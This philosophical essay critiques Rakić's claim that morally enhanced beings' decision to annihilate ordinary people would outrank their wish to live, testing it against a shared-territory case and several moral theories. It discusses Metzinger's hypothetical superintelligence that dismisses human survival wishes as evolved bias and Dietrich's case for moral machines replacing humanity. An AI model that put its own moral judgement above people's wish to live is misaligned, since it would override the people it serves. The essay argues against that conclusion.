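# Moral enhancement and the authority to decide against others' wish to live

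## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, the philosopher Vojin Rakić (2015) claims that if beings with better moral judgement than ordinary people decided that ordinary people should cease to exist, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to ordinary people's wish to go on living. The claim comes from a debate in bioethics about moral enhancement, in which participants ask whether drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation could make people morally better than upbringing and education have, and whether anyone should use such means.

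Rakić did not expect morally better beings to decide to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that most people have scruples about wiping out chimpanzees or dogs, so such beings would probably have stronger scruples about wiping out people, to whom they would also owe their existence. He did not rule it out, though, and his claim covers the case in which they decide to do it anyway. He offered a short deductive argument as proof, and concluded from the claim that people now have a moral duty to create such beings.

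### Better judgement, better motives, better conduct

Moral enhancement, in the broadest sense, is any change that improves an agent's moral judgement, motives or conduct. One of these can improve without the others. Rakić illustrates the difference with an everyday example. He imagines himself, unenhanced, boarding a bus and grabbing the only free seat before a slower passenger, an elderly lady or a woman in her ninth month of pregnancy, can reach it. He is tired, knows that he is behaving badly, and does not brag about it afterwards.

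This man judged correctly but was poorly motivated, and better motives would have kept him on his feet. Better judgement would help a different passenger, one who has never realised that a pregnant woman has a stronger claim to a seat. A conductor who fined seat-grabbers might improve both men's conduct without changing what either believes or cares about. Some writers would not call that last change an enhancement, because they hold, as *Rage against the authority machines* does, that rewards, punishments and mere conformity cannot by themselves make anyone a better moral agent. The threefold division is widely shared in the field, and reviews such as *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* still sort proposals into motivational, cognitive and behavioural ones.

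Individual authors often mean only one of the three. Douglas (2008), in his early and influential paper *Moral Enhancement*, applies the term only to motives. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her morally better future motives, taken together. His examples are a weaker aversion to certain racial groups and a weaker impulse to violence. He says he is not claiming that the enhanced person has a better character or will act better than before. He also allows that improved motives can lead someone to harm others, for instance when an attempt to help goes wrong or when a concern for justice moves her to punish a wrongdoer. Because the definition requires only a reasonable expectation of better motives, a person can meet it even if her motives don't improve.

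Rakić also treats motivation as central. He thinks the great defect of human beings is the gap between what they believe they ought to do and what they do, and that moral enhancement consists above all in closing it. His claim about annihilation, however, rests on the enhanced beings' better judgement.

Calling someone "enhanced" settles very little until we know what has improved. A woman who has lost her dislike of some ethnic group is a better person for it, but nobody would conclude that she should now decide who lives. In this report, "the enhanced" are agents credited, rightly or wrongly, with better moral judgement, and "the less enhanced" are the people they make decisions about. Whether the enhanced deserve that credit depends on the moral standard, meaning the theory or measure someone uses to judge decisions and agents morally better or worse.

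### Moral status

The term "moral enhancement" is ambiguous in a second way. The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguished the two senses in a 2013 journal article, *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. A disposition enhancement raises the moral value of an agent's actions or character, as do all the changes described so far. A status enhancement strengthens a being's claim to good treatment and reduces the kinds of harm that others may permissibly do to it. Agar's example is a sheep that gains the mental powers of a human being through cybernetic modification. The sheep would then qualify for the moral protections that persons enjoy, even if it had not become kind or honest.

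Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right, and so what others may do to it. Agar takes the idea from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who distinguishes it from moral standing. A being has standing if it counts at all in its own right; status is comparative, so one being with standing may count for more than another. (Rakić's paper and the note by Agar that it answers use "standing" in their titles where Buchanan would say "status".) On a common view, a rock has no moral status, a cat has some, and a person has more. Agar mostly uses an account on which the capacity for practical reason makes someone a person. Persons can give and weigh reasons for what they do, and can hold one another to account.

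The literature uses "mere person" as a neutral term for a being who meets the conditions for personhood but not for any higher status. Rakić says more simply that mere persons are currently existing humans, but adds that some humans do not meet the criteria for personhood. A post-person is a hypothetical being with a higher moral status than a person. Whether such a being could exist is disputed.

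Judging well and having a higher moral status seem to be different things. A hospital with two equally injured patients does not treat the more virtuous one first, even if the staff prefer that patient. Some theories do connect the two. Agar notes that, for philosophers in the tradition of Kant, persons are entitled to respect because they can make moral judgements. Rakić connects them much more closely by ranking beings in three grades of moral status: sentient creatures that cannot reason morally, mere persons who can but do not always act on their reasoning, and post-persons who always do. On his definitions, therefore, the beings who might annihilate humanity are morally better than their victims and also have a higher moral status. These would be two separate reasons for giving way to them, and a reader could accept one without accepting the other.

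### How the question arose

One strand of the debate began as a worry about equality. In 2004 Francis Fukuyama, a critic of the movement to take human beings beyond their natural limits through technology, asked what rights enhanced creatures would claim and what rights they would possess "when compared to those left behind". Thomas Douglas (2015), in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, traces much of the later writing on moral status to this speculative remark. He finds in it both the worry that enhanced beings might claim greater rights than everyone else and the worry that they might actually have them.

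Moral enhancement in the sense of better dispositions entered the discussion separately, as a means of survival. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity urgently needed to improve its moral character to avoid destroying itself. They restated the argument and defended it against critics in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They suggest that human moral psychology took shape in small groups whose simple tools could affect only their immediate surroundings. People now live in vast societies with technology that can affect the whole planet and the far future. Harm is also easier to do than good. Any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers will never be in a position to save as many. And as biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism give perhaps millions of individuals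 the means of destroying life on Earth, which only a few states had before, a tiny number of malevolent people could destroy it. Persson and Savulescu doubted that moral education alone would be enough, and they wanted research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

The following year, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan asked whether enhancement could produce beings of higher moral status than persons. *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, Powell's editorial introducing Agar's article, credits Buchanan with the first systematic treatment of the question. Buchanan was sceptical. He thought that personhood was a threshold, and that someone already past it gains no further moral status by reasoning better.

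Agar disagreed and was alarmed. He argued that post-persons are possible and that creating them would be wrong, because their needs would rightly take precedence over those of mere persons, whom they might be entitled to sacrifice. He assumed that post-persons would not abuse their power and would treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. On that assumption, mere persons have no complaint against the decision to sacrifice them, only against whoever chose to create post-persons knowing what morally correct post-persons would do.

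Several philosophers replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. According to Rakić, Robert Sparrow thought post-persons possible but undesirable, Michael Hauskeller and arguably David Wasserman thought them unlikely but not undesirable, and Persson and Douglas thought them both possible and desirable. Later that year, Agar (2013) responded to a challenge from Persson in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*. Rakić reversed Agar's title for his own paper.

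Rakić replies to Agar that people should create post-persons only if their higher status comes with better morality. In that case, he thinks post-persons would be unlikely to sacrifice ordinary people, though like Agar he will not rule it out in a supreme emergency or for some supreme benefit. Agar considers this possibility the main reason never to create post-persons. Rakić answers that if post-persons did decide to annihilate ordinary people, their decision would be the morally superior stance. Persson and Savulescu had urged moral enhancement so that humanity might survive, but seven years later Rakić was using it to argue that the wish to survive ranks below someone else's judgement. He insists that moral enhancement be voluntary, because a moral agent needs free will, but he sets no such condition on the decision to end the lives of people who do not want to die.

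In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, a later article that cites Rakić, Crutchfield argues that morally enhanced post-persons would resemble the best people there have been. One of his models is Leopold Socha, the Polish sewer inspector who risked his life to keep a group of Jews alive beneath the streets of Lvov. Such people put the interests of others before their own, so post-persons could be expected to do the same for everyone else. That may be a good reason to think post-persons would never decide against others' wish to live, but Rakić's claim concerns what follows if they do.

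### Four questions in one

After setting out his proof Rakić writes that anyone who cares about morality should accept what post-persons judge to be morally preferable, and ought to act in accordance with that judgement as well. This is a great deal for one sentence. It passes from the quality of a judgement to what other people should believe, and from there to what they should do. Four questions need separate answers:

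1. Is the decision right?
2. Should others believe that it is right?
3. May the enhanced carry it out?
4. Must the less enhanced submit to it?

The first question is whether the decision is right, which depends on the moral standard. The second is whether other people have reason to believe it is right. The answers can differ, because a lucky guess can be right when nobody has reason to believe it, and a careful expert can deserve belief even when she is wrong. Believing a moral claim because a better judge asserts it is called deference. The case for deference depends on how reliable the judge is and on what other people can know about her reliability.

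Neither answer establishes what anyone may do. If a surgeon is right that a competent patient needs his leg amputated, and he believes her but refuses, she still may not amputate. People often keep a say over their own bodies and lives even when someone else knows better. The third question is whether they can lose that say when the better judges are enhanced and a whole population's existence is at stake.

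The fourth does not follow from the third, though the two are easy to confuse because people naturally assume that if one party may do something, the other must put up with it. At an auction, two bidders may each try to win a painting, and neither has to let the other have it. A duty to submit requires something more than permission, such as practical authority, which is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply. Practical authority does not depend on being right every time, since a referee's mistaken call still binds the players. Being right does not confer it either, since even the best-informed spectator cannot award penalties.

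### The shared-territory case

In a hypothetical case, one hundred million enhanced agents share a territory with one million less enhanced people, who use 1% of its resources. The less enhanced people wish to live, but the enhanced agents unanimously decide to kill them painlessly. Every enhanced agent sincerely believes, on moral grounds, that this is the right thing to do.

The details of the case rule out some easy replies. The decision is sincere because, if it were a cover for greed, one could condemn it without learning anything about better judgement. Agar similarly stipulates that his post-persons do not abuse their power. The better judges are unanimous, so the million cannot appeal to a dissenter among them. Because the deaths are painless, an objection has to be about killing, not about suffering in the process. Since the million wish to live, this is not euthanasia. Persson and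 Savulescu accept that killing may benefit a person whose life is worse than non-existence, but a settled wish to go on living is at least some evidence that a person's life is not that bad.

The enhanced stand to gain from the resources. Moral theories differ on how much this gain should count, if at all. Nothing in the description puts the hundred million in danger, so they cannot claim that they are killing to save themselves.

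The case leaves open whether the enhanced are post-persons and whether their decision is right. They are credited with better moral judgement, but any claim that they have higher status would need a separate argument. Stipulating that their decision is right would assume what Rakić set out to prove.

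## Does it follow from better moral judgement that the decision is right?

Rakić offers his claim as something he has proved. An inductive argument, he points out, only makes its conclusion probable, whereas the premises of a deductive argument already contain the conclusion. He therefore thinks his own deduction gives firmer support than anything Agar or Agar's critics had offered. It is short:

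1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
2. Post-persons, as he defines them, are morally enhanced.
3. So post-persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.

This syllogism is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. The second premise is true by definition, so the argument's soundness depends on the first. Even if the first is true, the conclusion only compares two groups of judges. It doesn't mention annihilation or anyone's wish to live. He goes beyond this conclusion when he says that a decision to annihilate ordinary people would be "by necessity a morally superior stance" and when he derives duties from that claim.

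The words "by necessity" make the gap between better moral judgement and a right decision look smaller than it is. In a valid argument the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises, but that does not guarantee that every decision the better judges make is right.

Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, repeat the deduction and go further. If post-persons did seriously endanger ordinary people, they write, the post-persons would be morally justified in doing so. The earlier paper had only ranked the decision above the wish. Two stances can both be wrong, one of them less badly: a court that sends an innocent man to prison for one year decides better than a court that sends him there for ten. So the later claim needs a premise of its own. Set out in full, the additions look like this:

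| Conclusion | What the syllogism lacks |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessarily superior to the wish to live | Post-persons judge better on every question, including this one; they decide as they judge; the wish to live is a rival judgement on the same question |
| The decision is justified | The better of the two stances is also right |
| Others should accept the decision and act on it | People should believe whatever better judges believe; whatever is morally preferable is also a duty, even if it costs people their lives |
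| People must create post-persons | The duty to become morally better covers making other beings who are better, and nothing outweighs it |

The premise that post-persons decide as they judge is the only one of these premises that needs no argument, because Rakić defines post-persons as beings who always act on their moral reasoning.

### Better motives and better beliefs

Rakić sometimes uses "moral enhancement" to include a better understanding of morality. Elsewhere he counts better understanding as cognitive enhancement and keeps "moral enhancement" for the motivation to do what one already believes to be right. His definition of post-persons follows this narrower use. A being could therefore meet the definition with moral beliefs no better than anyone else's, or much worse, but the first premise of the syllogism requires better ones.

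*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) shows how far a person's moral judgement can be from the right decision. It discusses the conflict between sympathy and bad morality, by which Bennett means a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and Jim is now talking of stealing his own children from the man who owns them. Huck knows only the principles of rural Missouri, where owning a slave is like owning anything else. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in the canoe, while Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck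 tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

Huck believes that he has been weak and wicked. Bennett stresses that every reason Huck considers is a reason to betray Jim, and that only a feeling counts against it. A reply in the same journal, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), observes that on this account, when sympathy triumphs over morality, irrationality also triumphs over reason. If Huck received the enhancement that Rakić describes, he would keep the same beliefs but act on them, and so he would hand Jim over.

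On a more generous reading, Huck is dimly aware that Jim is a person and a friend, though he could not have put this into words as a reason. This reading doesn't help the premise, because Huck's best moral insight would then lie in the reluctance that the enhancement would overcome.

Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the concentration camps. Himmler acted on principles he sincerely held, against some of his own feelings. He praised his generals for having carried out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". When his physician protested at the suffering, Himmler replied that it would be a great burden for him to bear. He did suffer from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the physician attributed to a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler had a morality, and that it was wicked. At least in this part of his life, Himmler did what he believed he ought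 to do, even though it made him suffer. To meet Rakić's definition of a post-person, he would only have needed to do so every time.

Bennett's third case is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who apparently felt no conflict between his principles and his sympathies. Edwards held that sinners deserve to suffer for ever. He argued carefully that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He seems to have felt no pity for the damned, and he taught that the saints in heaven will feel none either, because they will know that God has none. Bennett suspects that Edwards never had much pity, since he could adjust it to fit an authority's verdict.

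There are at least two ways to make people act reliably on their beliefs. One is to strengthen the will, and the other is to weaken the feelings that conflict with those beliefs. Bennett wants people to keep those feelings sharp, partly because they can expose a bad principle. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there turned him into something close to a pacifist. Bennett accepts that principle should sometimes override sympathy, as when a mother has to hand her screaming child to the doctor. But people whose feelings never conflict with their principles have lost one way of finding out that those principles are wrong.

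Rakić has a partial answer, which is that he thinks most people already have a sound sense of right and wrong. He notes that people rarely call a woman naive for keeping her promises or tell a man to drop a friend who is no longer useful. If ordinary moral beliefs are mostly sound, beings who always acted on them would behave much better than people do now. I think this is true, but it doesn't help in the one case his claim is about. Most people believe it is wrong to kill a million people who want to live, so beings who merely lived up to ordinary moral beliefs wouldn't do it. To decide on annihilation, they must have come to believe something that most people reject, and a stronger will doesn't ensure that the new belief is an improvement.

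In *Different games of moral bioenhancement* (2018), an exchange with his critic Wiseman, Rakić later granted that enhancing people's motivation to act morally can be effective only in a limited number of morally unambiguous cases. He was discussing real interventions, so this concession doesn't strictly apply to imaginary beings, but it fits the diagnosis because better motivation helps people who already know what they ought to do. If the killing in the shared-territory case is morally unambiguous at all, most people would say it is unambiguously wrong.

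The obvious repair is to include better understanding in the definition of moral enhancement. Rakić, in *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement And Ultimate Harm*, had already argued that a specific combination of cognitive and moral enhancement would improve both people's understanding of morality and the moral value of their actions. Crutchfield also defines moral enhancement broadly enough to include beliefs and evidence as well as motives and will. If the definition requires better beliefs, the first premise is true. But nobody can tell from the definition whether the hundred million meet it, and their sincerity and resolve would no longer be enough.

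### From better judges to a better verdict

Suppose the enhanced do understand morality better. To "make better judgements" can mean to judge better on the whole or to judge better on every question. People normally mean the first. A grandmaster is a better chess player than the members of the local club, even if one of them occasionally sees a move she missed. The syllogism needs the second meaning to reach a conclusion "by necessity", but its premises don't establish that the enhanced judge better on every question. A good record may make a single verdict more likely to be right, but the deduction was supposed to establish more than likelihood.

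Moral judgement can also improve on some questions without improving on others. The enhanced in the shared-territory case are sincere, but they stand to gain, and sincere people can still find a convenient conclusion more persuasive than they should.

Rakić could define a post-person as a being who judges better than ordinary people on every moral question. Every decision of a post-person would then rest on a better judgement than any opposing one. But a being who judged superbly on everything else and was mistaken about annihilation would not be a post-person, so anyone who thinks that killing the million is wrong could accept the definition and infer that the killers don't meet it. The definition would protect the claim from counterexamples, but the claim would no longer give the million any reason to think that it applied to the hundred million.

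### Is a wish the kind of thing a judgement can outrank?

Rakić compares a decision made on moral grounds with a wish to go on living. The decision rests on a judgement that can be correct or mistaken, whereas the wish is neither. Ranking the two on one scale may therefore be a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not.

Suppose an engineer correctly judges that the best route for a road runs across a farmer's field. The farmer has no opinion about routes. He just doesn't want to sell. Because his refusal isn't a judgement about engineering, her greater knowledge of roads doesn't answer it. The refusal may give him a claim against her, meaning that she owes it to him to leave the field alone unless something overrides the claim. If she is deciding what ought to be done, all things considered, that claim is one of the things she has to weigh.

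In the same way, the hundred million had to take the million's wish to live into account before they could judge well. If their decision is right, either the wish gives rise to no claims or something outweighs the claims it does give rise to. Rakić's deduction relies entirely on who is deciding and includes nothing that would outweigh such claims.

The comparison makes sense if we read it more charitably, as one between two opposed judgements. People who want to live usually also believe that it would be wrong to kill them, and this belief does compete with the judgement of the enhanced. Rakić may have had something like this in mind, since he describes a person's wish to survive at any cost as understandable but not morally justified, and "at any cost" implies a view about what may be given up. But if the million adopted the ethical views of the enhanced overnight and still desperately wanted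 to live, killing them would still go against their wish.

Rakić then moves from what post-persons judge to be "morally preferable" to what everyone ought to do. These differ when the sacrifice is large. Many people would say that giving a kidney to a stranger is morally better than keeping it, but few would call it a duty. Philosophers call acts that are good but go beyond duty supererogatory. Rakić mentions such acts, but his example is a donation to charity, which he says people know they should make. To conclude that people have a duty to go along with their own annihilation, he would have to hold that morality can require them to give up their lives. Some people do hold that, but it is a large assumption, and he doesn't state it.

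### Consent to enhancement but not to death

Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, proposed voluntary enhancement in place of the compulsory kind that Persson and Savulescu used to promote. A year later he added that beings coerced into becoming post-persons would have a lesser standing as moral beings. Rakić and Ćirković go further, holding that freedom is essential to being human and that taking it away already does people a degree of existential harm. They therefore object to the "god machine", a device in a thought experiment by Savulescu and Persson that would remove a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as she thought of it.

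One could defend requiring consent for enhancement but not for annihilation by appealing to results. Coercion spoils an enhancement because it produces a lesser moral agent, whereas a killing leaves no agent to be made lesser. This defence fits some of what Rakić wrote in 2015, but not the later paper, which treats the loss of freedom as a harm to the person who loses it. Rakić and Ćirković also say that an acceptable moral enhancement should include a long-term perspective and respect for the autonomy and liberty of others. Beings who really had that respect would have a strong reason to leave the million alone.

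Rakić holds that people have a moral duty to devote themselves to moral enhancement, but that nobody may force them to. He therefore accepts that someone can be right about what other people ought to do without being entitled to impose it on them. He would also have to explain why people may refuse moral enhancement, which he thinks is their duty, but may not refuse to die.

### The duty to create one's betters

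Rakić derives the duty to create post-persons from a duty to improve our moral judgements. But creating people with better judgement does not improve our own, just as a bad-tempered father does not become calmer by having a calm child. Rakić also allows for existing people to become post-persons themselves, perhaps gradually, and the duty fits that case better, though Crutchfield has argued that moral enhancement could disrupt someone's psychology so much that a different person results. Rakić and Ćirković appeal to a different duty, that of helping to establish a more moral world. People could fulfil that duty by creating new beings, but only if a world in which the better judges had killed everyone else would be more moral than the present one, which anyone who doubts that the killing is right will also doubt.

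The philosopher Eric Dietrich had already argued, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, for replacing human beings with something morally better, in his case intelligent machines. He starts from a similar duty. People don't have to get better at mathematics or music, but they do have to get better at being moral, because until they do, they will go on doing horrible things to one another and to other animals. He thinks they can't improve enough, because evolution has given them strong preferences for their kin, their own group and mating, and he traces child abuse, racism and rape to these preferences. Machines could have what is good in humanity, including art and science, without this inheritance. He concludes that people should build such machines and then bring about their own extinction.

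The claim that people can't improve enough is the weak point. Upbringing, law and argument may still change an evolved tendency, and Dietrich's own examples of moral progress include nations that once openly embraced slavery and came to see that it was wrong.

Dietrich's argument is nevertheless better built than Rakić's. He describes what moral improvement consists in, which he calls the Copernican turn. A person realises that she is not the centre of the universe and that other people's pain and hopes matter as hers do, and with this comes sympathy. Machines that had made this turn would have both better beliefs and better motives, so they would not be in Huck's position. Dietrich also gives a reason for humanity to go, the harm that people do, which readers can check and dispute without relying on anyone's credentials as a judge. His 2007 magazine article *After The Humans Are Gone* compares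 humans to asteroids and cites the biologist E.O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct in a century if people go on destroying the biosphere at the current rate.

Dietrich and Rakić draw opposite conclusions about killing from moral superiority. Dietrich thinks morally superior machines wouldn't kill us, so humans have to bring about their own extinction. Rakić thinks post-persons' moral superiority makes it unlikely that they would kill us, but that if they did, their superiority would mean the killing was right. Dietrich can draw his conclusion because he specifies what a morally superior being cares about. Rakić's definition leaves that open, so hardly anything post-persons sincerely decided to do could count as evidence that they weren't morally superior.

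Dietrich's argument also has a problem with consent. If everyone agreed to have no more children, humanity could end without anyone being killed. But if a million people refused, somebody would have to force them, and the machines presumably wouldn't. He also doesn't treat moral superiority as sufficient. In the 2007 article, he considers the objection that machines born into a finished scientific worldview would feel no awe and so would produce neither art nor profound science, leaving a world worse than ours. He replies that the intractable problems of philosophy, such as consciousness, would make them wonder. Whether or not that is convincing, he evidently thinks he has to show that nothing precious would be lost, and Rakić's deduction has no corresponding step.

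### The argument repaired

A defender of Rakić could stop ranking a decision above a wish and argue like this instead:

1. On the question of whether to end these people's lives, the enhanced know all the relevant facts, give every claim its true weight (including any that arise from the wish to live), and reason without error or self-interest.
2. Whatever judges in that position conclude is correct.
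3. The enhanced have concluded that they ought to end these people's lives.
4. They decide as they have concluded.
5. So their decision is right.

This version is valid and avoids the objections to the original. It requires good beliefs as well as firm motives, concerns this verdict rather than an average, and treats the wish as a source of claims. Its conclusion is that the decision is right, not just better than something else.

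Its first premise is very demanding. The shared-territory case stipulates that the hundred million are sincere, unanimous and better at moral judgement, but not that their judgement on this question is flawless. "True weight" also presupposes a moral standard that determines how much the million's claims weigh, and that standard can't simply be whatever the enhanced believe.

There are two ways to defend the second premise. The first is to say that flawless judges are correct because they detect what is right. In that case, some consideration other than their verdict must make the killing right, and it must be strong enough to override a million people's claims. The second is to say that what is right is simply whatever flawless judges would conclude. The defender then has to show that all such judges would agree, and two groups who made no mistakes but cared about different things might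 not.

The first and third premises may also be incompatible. If it is wrong to kill unwilling people who threaten nobody, judges who make no mistakes will never conclude that they ought to kill them. The defender therefore needs an independent reason to think that such judges could reach this verdict.

A more modest defender could claim that the judges are much more reliable than ordinary people on questions of this kind, instead of flawless. That is easier to believe, but it shows only that the decision is probably right, so Rakić no longer has a proof. Both versions also show at most that the decision is right. To establish a duty to submit, the defender must add that people have to cooperate in whatever is right even if they die as a result. To establish a duty to create such judges, the defender must add that having them in the world is worth what they might rightly decide to do.

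## What do different moral theories say about ending lives that people wish to keep?

The repaired version of Rakić's argument depends on judges who give every claim its true weight, and moral theories disagree about how much weight a wish to live has. For example, suppose that each of the million less enhanced people has 200 units of net welfare ahead of her, 210 of good minus 10 of bad. Each of the hundred million enhanced agents has 1,000 units ahead if they take all the resources, and 990 if they go on sharing. Killing the less enhanced people would take everything each victim has left and make each enhanced agent's future about 1% better.

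Leaving aside whether any of them is the correct measure, the main theories divide like this:

| Theory | What matters in this case | Is the killing right? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of welfare: 100,000 million units after the killing, 99,200 million with sharing | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | The same sum, with extra weight for the worse off | Depends on the extra weight |
| Negative utilitarianism | The sum of suffering | Yes |
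| Preference utilitarianism | One person's wish to live against a hundred agents' wishes for a little more | Yes, unless each wish to live weighs more than 1,000 units |
| Scanlon's contractualism | One person's loss of 200 against one person's gain of 10 | No |
| Kantian ethics | Whether the killing respects the million as persons | No |
| Rights with a threshold | Whether the gains are large enough to override a right to life | No, unless the threshold is low |

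### Adding up welfare

Total utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater sum of welfare. The enhanced would gain 1,000 million units and the less enhanced would lose 200 million, so killing the less enhanced would increase total welfare by 800 million units, or 0.8%. The wish of these million people to live counts only through the welfare they would have had, and a painless death leaves none of them to feel frustrated.

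A margin of 0.8% is thin. For every person killed, a hundred enhanced agents gain ten units each, a total of 1,000 units compared with 200. Sharing would be better if each of them stood to gain less than two units, or if the killing made the survivors so wary of one another that each lost more than eight. They might well be wary after killing a hundredth of the population for a 1% improvement, especially if enhancement continues and some of them expect to fall behind. A total utilitarian may answer that the figures already include such effects, in which case the verdict stands.

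A variant that maximises the average welfare of the people still alive also favours the killing, but for a worse reason. The killing raises the average from about 982 units to 1,000. It would still raise the average to 990 if the enhanced gained nothing, because it removes people whose lives are less good.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This gives the million's losses more weight, but not always enough to make killing them wrong. One way to apply the idea is to take the square root of each person's remaining welfare before adding. Each victim's loss then counts for 14.1 and the combined gains of a hundred enhanced agents for 15.9, so the killing is still right. With cube roots the figures are 5.8 and 3.3, so the killing is wrong. The verdict therefore depends on which function is used, and the general idea of giving priority to the worse off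 doesn't determine that choice.

### The world-exploder

In the form of negative utilitarianism that critics usually attack, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would leave a smaller sum of suffering. The million have 10 million units of suffering ahead of them, and a painless death would prevent all of it. Their 210 million units of good don't count. Extra resources for the enhanced matter only if they change how much the enhanced suffer. If the enhanced will ever suffer at all, painlessly killing everybody would leave the least suffering, so a consistent negative utilitarian would favor that over killing only the million.

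In *Negative Utilitarianism*, a short 1958 note, the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this implication into an objection to Karl Popper, who had proposed that people should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Popper's principle would therefore make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon, which Smart thought plainly wicked. He added that the same reasoning would justify ordinary murder, since the toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back".

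Popper had two further principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to oppose tyranny, and someone who blew up the world to end suffering would seem to violate both. Smart replied that people oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, whereas the explosion would leave no one to suffer later. He argued that if reducing suffering is the basic principle, it should override the other two.

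Smart believed that traditional utilitarianism did better, because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, answers that this defence fails whenever the killer can replace the lives lost with something better. In one of his cases, someone can painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, perhaps genetically modified or artificial, whose total welfare will be slightly greater. In another, the Earth is already a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill its inhabitants and replace them with slightly happier ones. Traditional utilitarianism implies that both killings are right. It also implies that killing can be right when it increases suffering but increases happiness by more, which a negative utilitarian would condemn.

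Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against the negative version. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who rejects negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to traditional utilitarianism. He then looked for objections that don't, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* disputes that he found any. The parallel doesn't show that either theory is right, and someone who finds both killings monstrous can take Knutsson's paper as a reason to give up both theories.

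A traditional utilitarian has one way to avoid endorsing the killing in Knutsson's cases, which is to count only the welfare of people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone does. The happier replacements don't exist yet, so their happiness can't justify killing anybody. This doesn't protect the less enhanced million, because the hundred million who stand to gain already exist, and their gains count on any version of the theory.

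Knutsson also defends the negative utilitarian verdict directly. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and gives the examples of putting down an injured animal, shooting someone who is about to attack the public, and fighting a war to prevent more violence. The shared-territory case differs from all of these. The million people are harmless and have said they want to live, whereas the animal can't say so and the attacker is a threat.

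He also doubts that positive welfare exists. In his own experience, even major accomplishments have brought mainly relief, and he has never had a feeling he would rate above neutral. If this were true of everyone, the million's 210 units of good would not exist, and they would lose nothing by dying. Knutsson doesn't insist that people who report positive experiences are misperceiving them. He thinks the disagreement may be about how people choose to label an experience. A difference in labeling seems a poor reason to overrule a million people who call their own experiences positive.

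Utilitarians of both kinds often reply that such killings would hardly ever be the best act in real life, and that people do most good by acquiring a firm disposition not to kill. Knutsson finds that both replies work about equally well for the two theories. Neither reply changes the standard of rightness. If the hundred million had been brought up never to kill and therefore spared the million, a total utilitarian would have to say that they had acted wrongly, though from a disposition it was good for them to have. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, responds more radically by changing what the theory counts. He rebuilds negative utilitarianism around needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it does not imply a duty to end all sentient life.

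### The wish to live as a bias

Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence, or at least being born human, is bad. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent machine, built by people, that is altruistic and respects their interests. It also reasons about morality better than they do, and they acknowledge this. Out of compassion, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

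The machine bases this conclusion partly on data showing that conscious creatures suffer and have their preferences frustrated far more than they notice, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems. It observes that people already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering more than increasing joy, although they haven't realised it. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It attributes people's resistance to what Metzinger calls existence bias, an evolved readiness to do almost anything to go on living, whether or not that is in one's interest.

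This last step threatens the million more than any sum does, because it treats their wish to live as a symptom of evolved bias rather than a reason to let them live. But an evolutionary explanation of a desire doesn't show that its object is bad. Evolution also explains hunger, and food is still good for hungry people. The same kind of explanation applies to the machine's own premise that suffering is more urgent than joy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that evolution may have made pains more intense than pleasures because animals can lose their chances of reproducing much faster than they can gain them. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. If an evolved origin discredits the wish to live, it should also cast doubt on the urgency of pain. Metzinger's machine tries to make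 people's own values consistent, not to discover moral facts, so it needs a reason to keep one evolved attitude and discard the other.

Metzinger acknowledges that the machine's factual premise might be false, or that meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might make it false. In the shared-territory case it is false by stipulation, since each of the million people has 21 times as much good ahead as bad. He also points out that anti-natalists generally ask people to stop having children, not to kill existing people. That fits the premise that nobody suffers from not existing, which is a reason not to create someone. A woman who is already alive won't suffer from being dead either, but she will have lost the life she would otherwise have had.

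### How strong is a wish?

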